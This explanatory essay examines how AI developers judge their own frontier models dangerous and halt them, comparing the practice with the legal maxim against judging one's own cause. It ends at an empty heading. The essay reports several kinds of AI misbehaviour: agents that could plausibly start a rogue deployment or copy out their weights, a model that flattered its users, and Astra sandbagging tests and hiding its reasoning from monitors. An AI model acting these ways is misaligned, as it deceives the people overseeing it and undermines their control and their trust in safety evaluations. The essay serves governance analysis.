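# How AI Developers Judge Their Own Systems Dangerous and Decide to Halt Them

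## What does a developer decide when it calls its own AI system dangerous?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability of its time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and a few other companies build such models. These developers test their own models for abilities that could do severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. They use the results to decide whether to continue training a model, let their staff use it or release it to the public. The standard for a frontier model rises quickly. GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI thought too risky to release in full in 2019, would fall far below it today.

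### Why a model can be dangerous before release

A developer first trains a model by running a program over vast amounts of text and other data. The program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until the output is good. The developer then trains the model further, often by trial and reward (reinforcement learning), to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. Next, employees use the model internally for coding and experiments, often for weeks before outsiders see it. At release, customers get access through an app or a programming interface, or download the weights if the developer publishes them.

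*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, explains why testing just before release is too late for AI. Most products, such as cars, endanger people only once they are sold, but an AI model can do harm before its release. Thieves can steal its weights, and employees can misuse it. During training or internal use, the model itself may also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. METR asked developers to test at the latest before widespread internal use, and pointed out that training is the hardest step to undo. A developer can take a model off the market, but the weights can still be stolen for as long as the developer keeps them.

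There is now some evidence on models acting by themselves. In spring 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR qualified this conclusion with "plausibly" and "minimal", and did not report a catastrophe in the making. Still, none of this danger depended on releasing the models. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability.

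### Classifications and halts

Developers set out in advance which capabilities they will treat as dangerous and how they will respond, in a published policy called a safety framework. The framework centers on capability thresholds, which describe the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its users, limiting access and protecting the weights from theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

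OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making one without a human when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified them.

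A classification is the developer's finding that a model has, has not, or may have reached a capability threshold. The "may have" finding is important because tests often fail to settle the question. Anthropic (2023) conceded in a February 2026 entry in its framework's public change log that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it would like.

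A halt is any decision to stop or hold back a model. There are five kinds:

- A training pause stops the work that makes a model more capable. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts, the company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in summer 2026.
- A limit on internal use restricts the developer's own staff. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reported that OpenAI had paused internal use of a long-running model, whose behaviour its earlier tests had missed, and then brought it back in part.
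- A withheld release keeps a finished model from the public, as OpenAI did with the full GPT-2 in 2019.
- A restricted release gives a model to chosen users only. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software.
- A withdrawal takes back a model already in use. OpenAI pulled a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it flattered its users, an episode that Ynetnews' *'We messed up': OpenAI panics over GPT-4o’s overly obedient behavior* describes.

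Developers often do not halt a model they classify as dangerous, because most frameworks allow its sale once the safeguards are good enough. They also halt models over problems for which no framework had a threshold, such as flattery. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, noted that Anthropic's framework of February 2026 no longer mentioned cyber operations. In April 2026, the company kept Mythos Preview from general sale because of its hacking ability.

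### Four jobs in one company

A developer deciding whether its own AI system is dangerous writes the rule, finds the facts, gives the verdict and carries it out, though it may take advice. A legal system usually divides this work among a legislature, investigators, a court and the police.

Anthropic issued eight versions of its rule, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and May 2026. Some changes tightened the rule, such as one in April 2026 that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers. Others loosened it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its stricter security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, and that same month it released the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, but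 it shows that the company could change a standard it had to meet. xAI's rule allows it to release a model that answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on a biology and chemistry test. xAI chose that threshold itself and developed the test with an outside partner.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shows most clearly how a developer gathers evidence and then reaches a verdict. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and classifications. An in-house group, the Frontier Red Team, tested several snapshots of each model taken at different points in training, including versions that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It took the cautious approach of counting the highest score that any snapshot reached. A second in-house group criticised the team's report, and Anthropic consulted outside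 experts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. Similarly, at OpenAI an internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designated person makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk.

A developer that judges its system dangerous acts on that judgment by switching on the safeguards, or by stopping the training run or the launch. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. These conditions apply only when the developer itself concludes that it cannot manage the risk. Microsoft, for instance, promised to pause "if [...] we identify a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate".

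### How the practice arose

In February 2019 OpenAI had a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that wrote unusually coherent text, and it worried that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It had no framework or threshold for judging the danger. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work anyway. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the larger ones with selected partners, after weighing how easily each size produced convincing text and how soon others would build the same thing.

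OpenAI released the full model in November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports findings from nine months of study. In a Cornell University survey, readers gave the largest model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model, and OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this can't show whether the delay was needed, because only OpenAI and its partners had the largest model until then. Other groups had meanwhile released larger models.

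Developers began adopting written rules in 2023. METR proposed the idea of a safety framework, Anthropic published the first in September, and OpenAI adopted its own later that year. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, also from 2023, recommended the same approach, in which developers set thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and are prepared to pause if the safeguards are missing.

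On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), leaves the judgement with the companies. They set the thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and go ahead only if they assess that the remaining risk is low enough. They also consider outside evaluators' results as appropriate, and explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America,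 Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt but added that regulation would have to accompany it.

Developers first treated models as dangerous under these frameworks in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) identified it as the company's first product with a High classification for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* states that there was no definitive evidence the model could help a novice cause biological harm, and presents the classification as a precaution. Both companies treated their models as dangerous without confirming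 that they were, and both still put them on sale.

By late 2026, developers were classifying models as dangerous even to train. On 1 September, for example, OpenAI placed its model Astra at the Critical level for cyberattacks, the first it had put there.

### What the developer stands to gain or lose

A developer that finds its model below a threshold can sell it at once and avoid paying for stronger safeguards. If the finding is wrong, the developer may face lawsuits and lose trust, but much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

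Finding a system dangerous is expensive for its developer, takes time, and can annoy customers. OpenAI warned users in September 2026 that the safeguards on its newest model would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. Williams and Freund report that when Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause, one of its reasons was that the expense of declaring a threshold reached had given it an incentive not to do so. This admission was convenient for Anthropic, which was defending a looser policy, but it is hard to dismiss, because any rule that makes a finding expensive and leaves it to the company that bears the expense will create that incentive.

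Developers also have reasons to overstate danger. A company that admits its system is dangerous may earn trust from regulators and cautious customers, and announcing that a model can break into well-defended systems also advertises its ability. Investors disagree about how seriously to take such warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his talk of catastrophe, while another thought the warnings credible. A developer's interests can therefore favour either verdict, and its stake in the outcome conflicts with the old maxim that no one should judge their own case.

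Others could also influence or make this decision. Outside evaluators could test the model, competitors could expose or exploit a bad judgment, legislatures and courts could impose duties, and a government could forbid the release. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, told Axios that governments should step in at once because a temporary pause by one company would not be enough. But the developer has the model, the test results and most of the people who understand them. METR saw the internal models of four companies because those companies gave it access, and Anthropic has argued that no well-established organisations yet exist to carry out broader outside review. Anyone who took over the decision would need access to the model early enough, enough knowledge to dispute the developer's tests, and the power to enforce a different decision.

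## Why should no one be judge in his own cause?

The maxim that no one should be judge in his own cause, in Latin *nemo iudex in causa sua*, forbids a person from deciding a dispute in which he has a stake. Orth (2023) traces it to the *Corpus Juris Civilis*, a compilation of Roman law made more than 1,500 years ago. English judges adopted it into the common law, and Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and James Madison each built an argument about government on it. All three thought that a personal stake spoils judgment, but they disagreed about what to do when the person with the stake is also in charge.

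### Hobbes: an arbitrator for everyone except the sovereign

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes sets out what he calls laws of nature, rules that reason recommends to anyone who wants peace. Several concern disputes. People may disagree about whether a man did something and, if he did, whether it was against the law. Hobbes argues that unless both sides agree to accept someone else's decision, they are as far from peace as ever, so they must submit to an arbitrator.

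Hobbes gave two reasons why no one should judge his own case. The first is that we have to presume everyone acts for his own benefit. The second is that the parties are entitled to equal treatment, so even a perfectly fair man could not settle his own dispute. If one party may judge the case, so may the other, and the quarrel continues.

Hobbes also ruled out as judge any outsider who would get more profit, honour or pleasure from one side's victory. Such a person has taken a bribe, "though an unavoidable bribe", and nobody can be obliged to trust him. He may never have asked for the bribe and may even resist its influence, but the losing side cannot know that.

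Reason alone will not make people obey an arbitrator. Hobbes thought that agreements without force behind them "are but words", so he wanted people to set up a sovereign, a ruler or assembly strong enough to frighten everyone into keeping the peace. In his account, each subject authorises whatever the sovereign does. You cannot wrong a man by doing what he has authorised, so no subject can accuse the sovereign of injustice. Hobbes added that a judge placed over the sovereign would be a new sovereign, who would need another judge over him, and so on without end, so there must be someone whom no one may judge. He accepted this because he thought civil war was far worse.

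### Locke: who judges the ruler?

In *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), Locke used the same worry about partial judges to argue against absolute rulers. He imagined people living without a government but still under a moral law, which he believed anyone could discover by reason. Each person may punish those who break this law, as far as necessary to repair the harm and deter others.

Locke himself raises the objection that these people would be judging their own cases. Self-love would make them lenient towards themselves and their friends, and anger would make them punish others too harshly. A man unjust enough to injure his brother is unlikely to condemn himself for it. Locke also notes that people take too little trouble over disputes that don't affect them, so having no stake in a case does not by itself make someone a good judge of it.

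He concluded that people without a government lack three things:

- A known law that everyone has accepted as the standard. The moral law may be plain, but people do not readily apply it to themselves, because interest biases them and many have never studied it.
- A known and "indifferent" judge, meaning an impartial one, with authority to settle disputes by that law.
- The power to carry out a sentence. Offenders resist, which makes punishing them dangerous.

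People get all three by handing their private right to punish over to the community, which for Locke is what makes a political society. People belong to the same political society if they share a law and a judge they can appeal to. Otherwise, they are still in the state of nature with each other.

An absolute monarch makes and enforces the law, and his subjects can appeal to nobody against him. By Locke's definition, he is therefore still in the state of nature with everyone he rules. People with no government can defend themselves, and anyone among them who judges wrongly has to answer to the rest. The monarch's subjects are worse off because they have disarmed themselves and armed him. Locke argued that it is much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than of 100,000 separate men, since nothing makes the commander's will any better than theirs.

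Locke agreed that absolute monarchs provide courts for quarrels between their subjects, but he gave them little credit for it, because any owner stops his working animals from hurting one another. He mocked the idea that people would protect themselves from polecats and foxes and then think it safe "to be devoured by lions". He also did not think a ruler's good character solved the problem. Early communities may well have trusted one excellent man to settle their disputes, but the same power then passed to successors who were not excellent. On his account, people felt safe only once a collective body made the laws and each of its members had to obey them.

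Locke says "the people shall be judge" of whether a ruler has broken his trust, because a ruler is like an agent, and whoever appoints an agent must be able to decide whether he has done his job and dismiss him if he hasn't. If the ruler refuses to accept the people's decision, no judge on earth is left. The injured party can only "appeal to heaven", by which Locke means fight, and must decide for himself when things are bad enough to justify fighting.

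This leaves the people judging a dispute in which they are one of the parties. Locke can say that the people lent the ruler his power, which gives them a right to judge but does not make them impartial. Hobbes would have objected that Locke had brought back the war that government exists to prevent. Locke himself called it a state of war, but thought it better than having no remedy. Neither found an impartial judge for the highest power in a state, and they disagreed about whether a ruler whom nobody can judge is more dangerous than a people who may judge and overthrow him.

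### Madison: when every judge is a party

In *The Federalist 10*, a newspaper essay of November 1787 supporting the proposed US Constitution, Madison applied the maxim to legislatures. He wrote that a man's interest in his own cause "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". A biased judge, unlike a corrupt one, may sincerely believe in his verdict.

Madison argued that groups are even less fit than individuals to be both judge and party, yet lawmaking constantly requires them to be both. When a legislature considers a law on private debts, creditors are a party on one side and debtors on the other. Landowners and manufacturers would decide differently about restricting foreign goods, and probably neither would consider only justice and the public good. On taxes, the majority saves every shilling it shifts onto the minority. Madison saw no neutral body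 that could decide these questions, and wrote that the parties "are and must be themselves the judges".

Madison did not expect wise leaders to solve this problem, since they "will not always be at the helm". He did not rely on conscience either, because he thought moral and religious motives fail to stop individuals from doing wrong and grow weaker as more people act together, which is when they are needed most.

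Madison defined a faction as a group united by an interest or passion opposed to other people's rights or to the common good. A government could remove the causes of faction only by destroying liberty or giving everyone the same opinions and interests, so he concluded that it could only control the effects. If a faction is in the minority, the majority can outvote it. To control a majority faction, Madison proposed electing representatives and making the republic large. A large country contains more interests, so any one of them is less likely to have a majority. If one does, its members will find it harder to discover their strength and act together. He admitted that ambitious or dishonest men might win elections and then betray the voters.

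Madison's remedy leaves each legislator partial but forces people with different stakes to agree before any of them gets his way. It depends on those differences, so it gives little protection when most of those who vote would gain from the same decision at everyone else's expense.

### The maxim in court

The leading English precedent is Bonham's Case of 1610. Thomas Bonham practised medicine in London without a licence from the College of Physicians, which fined and imprisoned him. Bonham sued for false imprisonment and won. Chief Justice Edward Coke objected that the College's censors were at once "judges, ministers, and parties". They gave the sentence and issued the summons, and the College kept part of the fine. Coke also suggested that the common law could override an Act of Parliament that allowed someone to judge his own cause, though legal historians still argue about how broadly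 he meant this.

In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had upheld orders in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. The House of Lords set his decision aside because of this interest. Lord Campbell said that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced Cottenham in the slightest, but that the courts must still treat the maxim as sacred. The company still won, because the Lords then reviewed the original orders, which a judge with no shares had made, and upheld them.

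The judges in *Dimes* made one exception. The appeal could not go ahead without the Lord Chancellor's signature on a document, and because nobody else could sign it, his interest did not invalidate the signature. Under this exception, called the rule of necessity, an interested judge may act when no disinterested one is available.

The main American example is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Will* (1980). Federal judges sued the government because Congress had cancelled their pay rises, and the Constitution forbids reducing a judge's pay while he is in office. The ruling would affect the pay of every federal judge, including the Justices themselves. A statute required judges to step aside from cases in which they had a financial interest, but the Court held that it did not disqualify them all when that would leave nobody to hear the case. In a later case about judges' pay, the Department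 of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* described the purpose of the rule as ensuring that litigants have "a fair forum".

The Court found that Congress had acted unconstitutionally when it revoked a pay rise that had already taken effect, but it reversed the part of the lower court's ruling that protected rises not yet in force. The Justices therefore decided partly against their own financial interest. That is mildly reassuring, but it can't show that they were unbiased, because no disinterested court ever considered the same question.

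Adrian Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, doubts that the rule of necessity is necessary. If every judge has a stake in a case, a court could refuse to hear it and leave the judges to seek a remedy through politics, as other people do. The Supreme Court has spoken of an absolute duty to decide cases within its jurisdiction, but federal judges decline such cases for many other reasons. The only defence Vermeule finds plausible is that letting judges hear suits over their own pay helps to stop politicians from cutting it in revenge for unwelcome rulings, which benefits the public as well as the judges.

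### Bias, accountability and public confidence

People who invoke the maxim may be objecting to several different things, and what cures one problem may do nothing for another.

The most familiar objection is that a stake in the case makes a judge partial, and so more likely to get the answer wrong, even if he is honest. Bassett and Perschbacher (2014), in *Perceptions of Justice*, point out that a judge is almost always the first person to assess his own bias and often the last, although people find it hard to judge their own conduct when someone with different sensibilities challenges it. A stake can also bias a judge against his own interest. When the drafters of the US Constitution debated whether members of Congress should set their own salaries, Roger Sherman feared that they would set them too low, presumably to avoid looking greedy. Replacing the judge with someone who has no stake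 addresses both kinds of error.

Locke objected to absolute rulers mainly because nobody can correct them when they are wrong or hold them to account. A disinterested judge could be just as unaccountable, and an interested one is much less dangerous if others can reverse his decision. Replacing the judge therefore won't solve this problem unless someone can overrule or dismiss the new one.

*Dimes* shows that people can object to a verdict even when it is right. The company deserved to win, and Lord Campbell did not think Cottenham had been biased, but the Lords still set aside Cottenham's decision. English judges took this further in *R v Sussex Justices* (1924). A magistrates' clerk belonged to a law firm that was acting against the defendant in a related claim, and he withdrew with the magistrates while they considered their verdict. They did not consult him, but the High Court still quashed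 the conviction, on the principle that people must be able to see that justice has been done. Daly, in *Administrative Law Values III*, quotes a similar explanation of why tribunals need independence, that it secures their impartiality in "the perception of the public" as well as in the minds of their members.

This concern is about more than appearances. Most people never see all the evidence in a case, so they must decide whether to believe the verdict partly by who gave it. An interested judge may therefore know that he is right and still be unable to give anyone else a good reason to believe him. Hobbes made the same point when he called a judge's interest in the outcome an unavoidable bribe.

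### Vermeule's case against the maxim

Vermeule thinks lawyers have mistaken a half-truth for a fundamental principle. The Supreme Court called the maxim "a mainstay of our system of government" in a 1995 case about whether a court could review the Attorney General's certification that a federal employee had been doing his job when he injured someone. The Attorney General had little at stake, except perhaps a wish to protect other government employees. Yet American law lets officials judge matters in which they have far more at stake. In many states, legislators draw the boundaries of the districts that elect them. Members of Congress vote on their own pay, and each house decides whether its members are qualified and whether to expel them. Government agencies write rules, investigate and prosecute people for breaking them, and then decide the cases. A federal judge accused of bias rules on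 the accusation herself, and if she sits on the Supreme Court, nobody can review her decision.

Flanagan (2007), in *Scalia, Hamdan and the Principles of Subject Matter Recusal*, had already written that the relationship between the maxim and the settled practice of constitutional courts was far from straightforward. Vermeule goes further and denies that the maxim is even a presumption with exceptions. The rule against killing has a few well-defined exceptions, such as self-defence, but the maxim has so many that he compares it to a house "made mostly of doors".

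One of his reasons is that there may be no impartial judge. In the early nineteenth century, some Americans feared that federal courts would enlarge their own power if they had the last word on federal law. Justice Joseph Story replied in 1816 that someone must have the last word, and that if the federal courts didn't, the state courts would, which would make them the judges of their own power. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron generalises this argument. Unless appeals go on forever, somebody's decision is final, and whoever makes it is in effect ruling on whether their own view is acceptable. This is close to Hobbes's endless chain of judges, although Waldron uses it to criticise the power of courts to overrule legislatures.

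Sometimes an impartial body is possible in theory, but politicians interfere with it. Reformers often want independent commissions to draw electoral districts. In 2011, Arizona's Republican governor and state senate dismissed the head of such a commission, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats. Commissioners who know they could be dismissed may adjust their decisions to avoid it.

Vermeule argues that even where an impartial judge is available, the drawbacks of using one may be too great. The simplest drawback is expense. Local tennis tournaments, for example, can't afford referees for the early rounds, so each player decides whether the balls on his own side are in or out. Players stay fairly honest because their opponents can retaliate, but Vermeule notes that this breaks down towards the end of a match, when there is less time left to retaliate.

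The rule can also exclude expertise, because the people who know most about a subject often have a stake in it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors, bring charges against them and then judge those charges, much the same arrangement that Coke had condemned 365 years earlier. The Court thought that a constitutional ban on combining these jobs would invalidate too many procedures that worked well.

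An outside judge may also gain power over the people he judges. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, Madison thought it indecent for members of Congress to decide their own pay. But he opposed letting the state legislatures pay them, since that would make them dependent on the states. Alexander Hamilton said, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." Madison suggested tying salaries to the price of wheat or some other commodity. Most delegates thought a fixed standard unpopular or unworkable, and they let Congress set its own pay by law.

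Finally, people with a stake may be more willing to act, or able to act faster. The Constitutional Convention let the president pardon traitors, even though Edmund Randolph warned that the traitors might be working for the president. Hamilton defended this by arguing that a well-timed pardon can end a rebellion, and that the moment might pass while a legislature was assembling.

Vermeule concludes that anyone who objects to a conflict of interest must also ask whether it is avoidable and, if it is, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. He offers no formula for weighing the good against the harm, and he admits that the answers depend on local facts that are often very uncertain. He also points out that moving the decision to someone else is only one way to limit self-dealing. For example, the Constitutional Convention feared that a majority in Congress might expel its opponents,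 so it required a two-thirds vote for expulsion but left the power with each house.

### Replies to Vermeule

American law often allows self-judging, but that does not show that it should. Vermeule recognises this, so he defends particular arrangements one at a time, but some of these arrangements are open to dispute. He justifies letting judges rule on their own bias partly because bringing in a second judge takes time and loses the first judge's knowledge of the case. Bassett and Perschbacher treat this practice as a flaw in the process. Even those who agree with them may find reform difficult. Orth argues that a court has no constitutional authority to disqualify one of its own sitting justices.

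Some evidence also suggests that the maxim has shaped the US Constitution more than Vermeule allows. One of his examples is that a vice president could arguably preside over his own impeachment trial. When the Senate tries a president, however, the Chief Justice presides instead of the vice president, who would become president if the Senate convicted. Amar (2026), in *Taney discussion of income tax from AUC notes*, cites several senators at Andrew Johnson's trial in 1868 who explained this provision by the maxim. They argued that its spirit also applied to Benjamin Wade, the senator next in line for the presidency. Their speeches are only modest evidence of what the drafters intended eighty years earlier. Most of these senators were also Johnson's political allies and would have been glad to exclude Wade's vote.

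Waldron is right that somebody must have the last word, but it doesn't follow that everyone who might have it has an equal stake. Of two judges who can each give a final decision, only the one who owns shares in the canal company stands to profit. Vermeule can accept this, because he asks us to compare the biases of the possible judges, and that comparison will sometimes clearly favour the outsider.

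Bonham's Case is also only partly similar to *Withrow*. The College of Physicians could imprison people and kept part of the fines it imposed, whereas the medical board's main penalty was suspending a doctor's licence. Vermeule answers that the fines presumably went to the College's treasury rather than to the censors themselves, and that Coke objected at least as much to the imprisonment. Both points are fair, but the cost-benefit analysis Vermeule recommends should include how much the judge's institution gains and how much harm a wrong verdict would do.

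Vermeule writes much more about the quality of decisions than about whether anyone will believe them. *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law*, a post on the legal blog Take Care that criticises his view, concentrates on the problem of belief. It considers President Donald Trump's dismissal of FBI director James Comey during an investigation that concerned the president. Trump might have been guilty and known it, or he might have sincerely but wrongly believed he was innocent. But even if he was innocent, the post argues, it would be nearly impossible to convince anyone who doubted it once he could end the investigation himself. Greater expertise or speed does not make up for this, because the doubters cannot check whether he used it well.

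The clearest limit on Vermeule's argument for leaving decisions with interested parties is that it is much weaker when nobody can reverse the decision or punish the person who made it. Most of the officials in his examples face such a check. Voters can remove legislators who pay themselves too much, and higher courts can review a trial judge's refusal to step aside, although they usually defer to her. When Randolph objected to letting the president pardon traitors, James Wilson replied that Congress could impeach a president who was himself involved. The Constitution excludes impeachment from the pardon power, so no president can use a pardon to stay in office. Vermeule counts such arrangements as substitutes for an impartial judge.

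## How does a developer classify a model?

Vermeule's substitutes for an impartial judge work only if someone can see how an interested party reached a decision and, if necessary, change the decision. At an AI developer, staff begin by describing how a model could help cause a catastrophe and setting a threshold at the point where its help would matter. They test the model, mostly with its safeguards off, and compare the results with what experts or novices can do alone. Then they judge whether the results rule out that the model has reached the threshold. An internal group reviews their work, senior executives approve it, and the company publishes some of its reasoning.

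### Routes to harm and thresholds

A threat model is a developer's account of how a particular harm could come about. It covers who might cause the harm, what they lack today, and how much of that an AI model could supply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In one, someone with roughly an undergraduate science degree wants to make a known weapon but lacks the knowledge. In the other, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities wants to develop a new weapon, but would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world who know how. Anthropic's system cards call the corresponding thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

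OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 draws a similar line. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company explains that a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical model could open routes that did not exist before. For biology and chemistry, the two companies' thresholds compare as follows:

| Threshold | What the model could do | What the developer then has to do |
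|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Give a novice meaningful help towards making a known threat | Have sufficient safeguards before release |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help someone with basic technical training to make or obtain a weapon of catastrophic potential, and use it | Keep its AI Safety Level 3 protections or better |
| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without a human | Have sufficient safeguards during development too |
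| Anthropic, CB-2 | Replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Extend those protections to more uses of the model, and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats |

Anthropic's Level 3 protections include programs that scan for dangerous requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the scanning, and security for the weights. Its duties at CB-2 are fairly light because in February 2026 it separated its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. It recommends that any developer with a CB-2 model make a strong argument that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, which would probably require protecting the weights even from well-resourced thieves. But it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

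Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In September 2025 it announced that it had sharpened their definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance and safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). It starts to apply safeguards before a model reaches a level. Its assessors identify risks, analyse the model's capabilities and then decide explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added another type of threshold, tracked capability levels, in some domains. The company judges both what a model can do, which tests can help with, and how much risk is acceptable, which no test can settle.

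The wording of a threshold leaves room for judgement. In footnotes, Anthropic limits CB-2 to weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and compares the model's help with what a team could do using the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's High level has a similar baseline, the tools of 2021. Fixed baselines are useful because a developer that compared each model only with the previous one could miss the total effect of many small improvements. But neither company has put a number on its main terms, so people who agree about every test result could still disagree about whether a model can "functionally substitute" for a specialist or gives a novice "meaningful" help.

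Anthropic accepts that it cannot yet specify in any detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post from 2025, similarly complains that OpenAI's framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves. Its author also thought that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model.

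### Testing with the safeguards off

Testers often use a version of the model that has not learned to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide abilities that someone who stole the weights or bypassed the safeguards could still exploit. In September 2026, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5.5 to measure how well the model could run a simulated covert influence campaign. The developer considers safeguards separately. OpenAI, for example, estimates how likely severe harm would be in actual use with the safeguards on.

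Developers test a model's biological abilities in several ways. In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model and judge whether its answers would help someone build a weapon. In an uplift trial, people attempt a task with the model's help, and the developer compares their results with those of people who worked without it. In automated tests, a program scores the model's answers to questions or small design problems. Anthropic used all three methods on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its tests of Claude Opus 4 a year earlier also covered whether the model could help someone evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders, according to a summary of Anthropic's system card.

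The developer chooses the tests, and each kind has its weaknesses. Exercises with people come closest to the situation the threshold describes, but they are slow and use few participants. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports that two experts in defence against chemical weapons tested the model's chemical abilities and found it useful but incapable of new insights. Two experts might well notice an obvious danger, but they can't show how much the model would help specialists with different gaps in their knowledge.

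Developers can easily run automated tests on many versions of a model, but these tests measure only fragments of the work, and few exist for the higher threshold. The Mythos Preview card describes several automated tests for CB-1 but only one for CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's later finding on Claude Mythos 5.1, lists a May 2026 task on designing RNA sequences as the most recent automated test for CB-2. According to the critique, Anthropic's finding depended mostly on exercises in which the model showed poor strategic judgement, failed to produce ideas of expert quality and gave badly calibrated technical advice.

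A test may also miss an ability because the testers did not try hard enough to bring it out, an effort developers call elicitation. A model that fails a problem at the first attempt may solve it if it reasons step by step, has better software tools, or can submit the best of many attempts. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked such basic techniques. In one domain, it could not establish from its tests that current models were below a threshold by the sixfold margin of scale its policy then required.

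Anthropic concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves some credit for publishing them, since outsiders would have had little chance of finding them, but the same company broke the rule, discovered the breach and judged how serious it was. It also changed the rule to allow six months between rounds of testing instead of three, and replaced the sixfold margin and a fixed share of computing power for elicitation with more general requirements. Anthropic made these changes because frequent deadlines had left its staff less time to improve the tests, and nobody could say with confidence what the right margin was. The general requirements may well have produced better tests, but they also made it harder for anyone to show that Anthropic had broken them.

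Testers now also have to consider that a model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. The model was also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which those monitors read.

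The researchers had told Astra to evade them, so their result shows only that it can sandbag when told to. OpenAI also found that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Even so, a low score is weaker evidence of low ability once a model can fake one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's 2025 framework listed sandbagging among the risks that the company did not yet know how to measure well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

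### When the results do not settle the question

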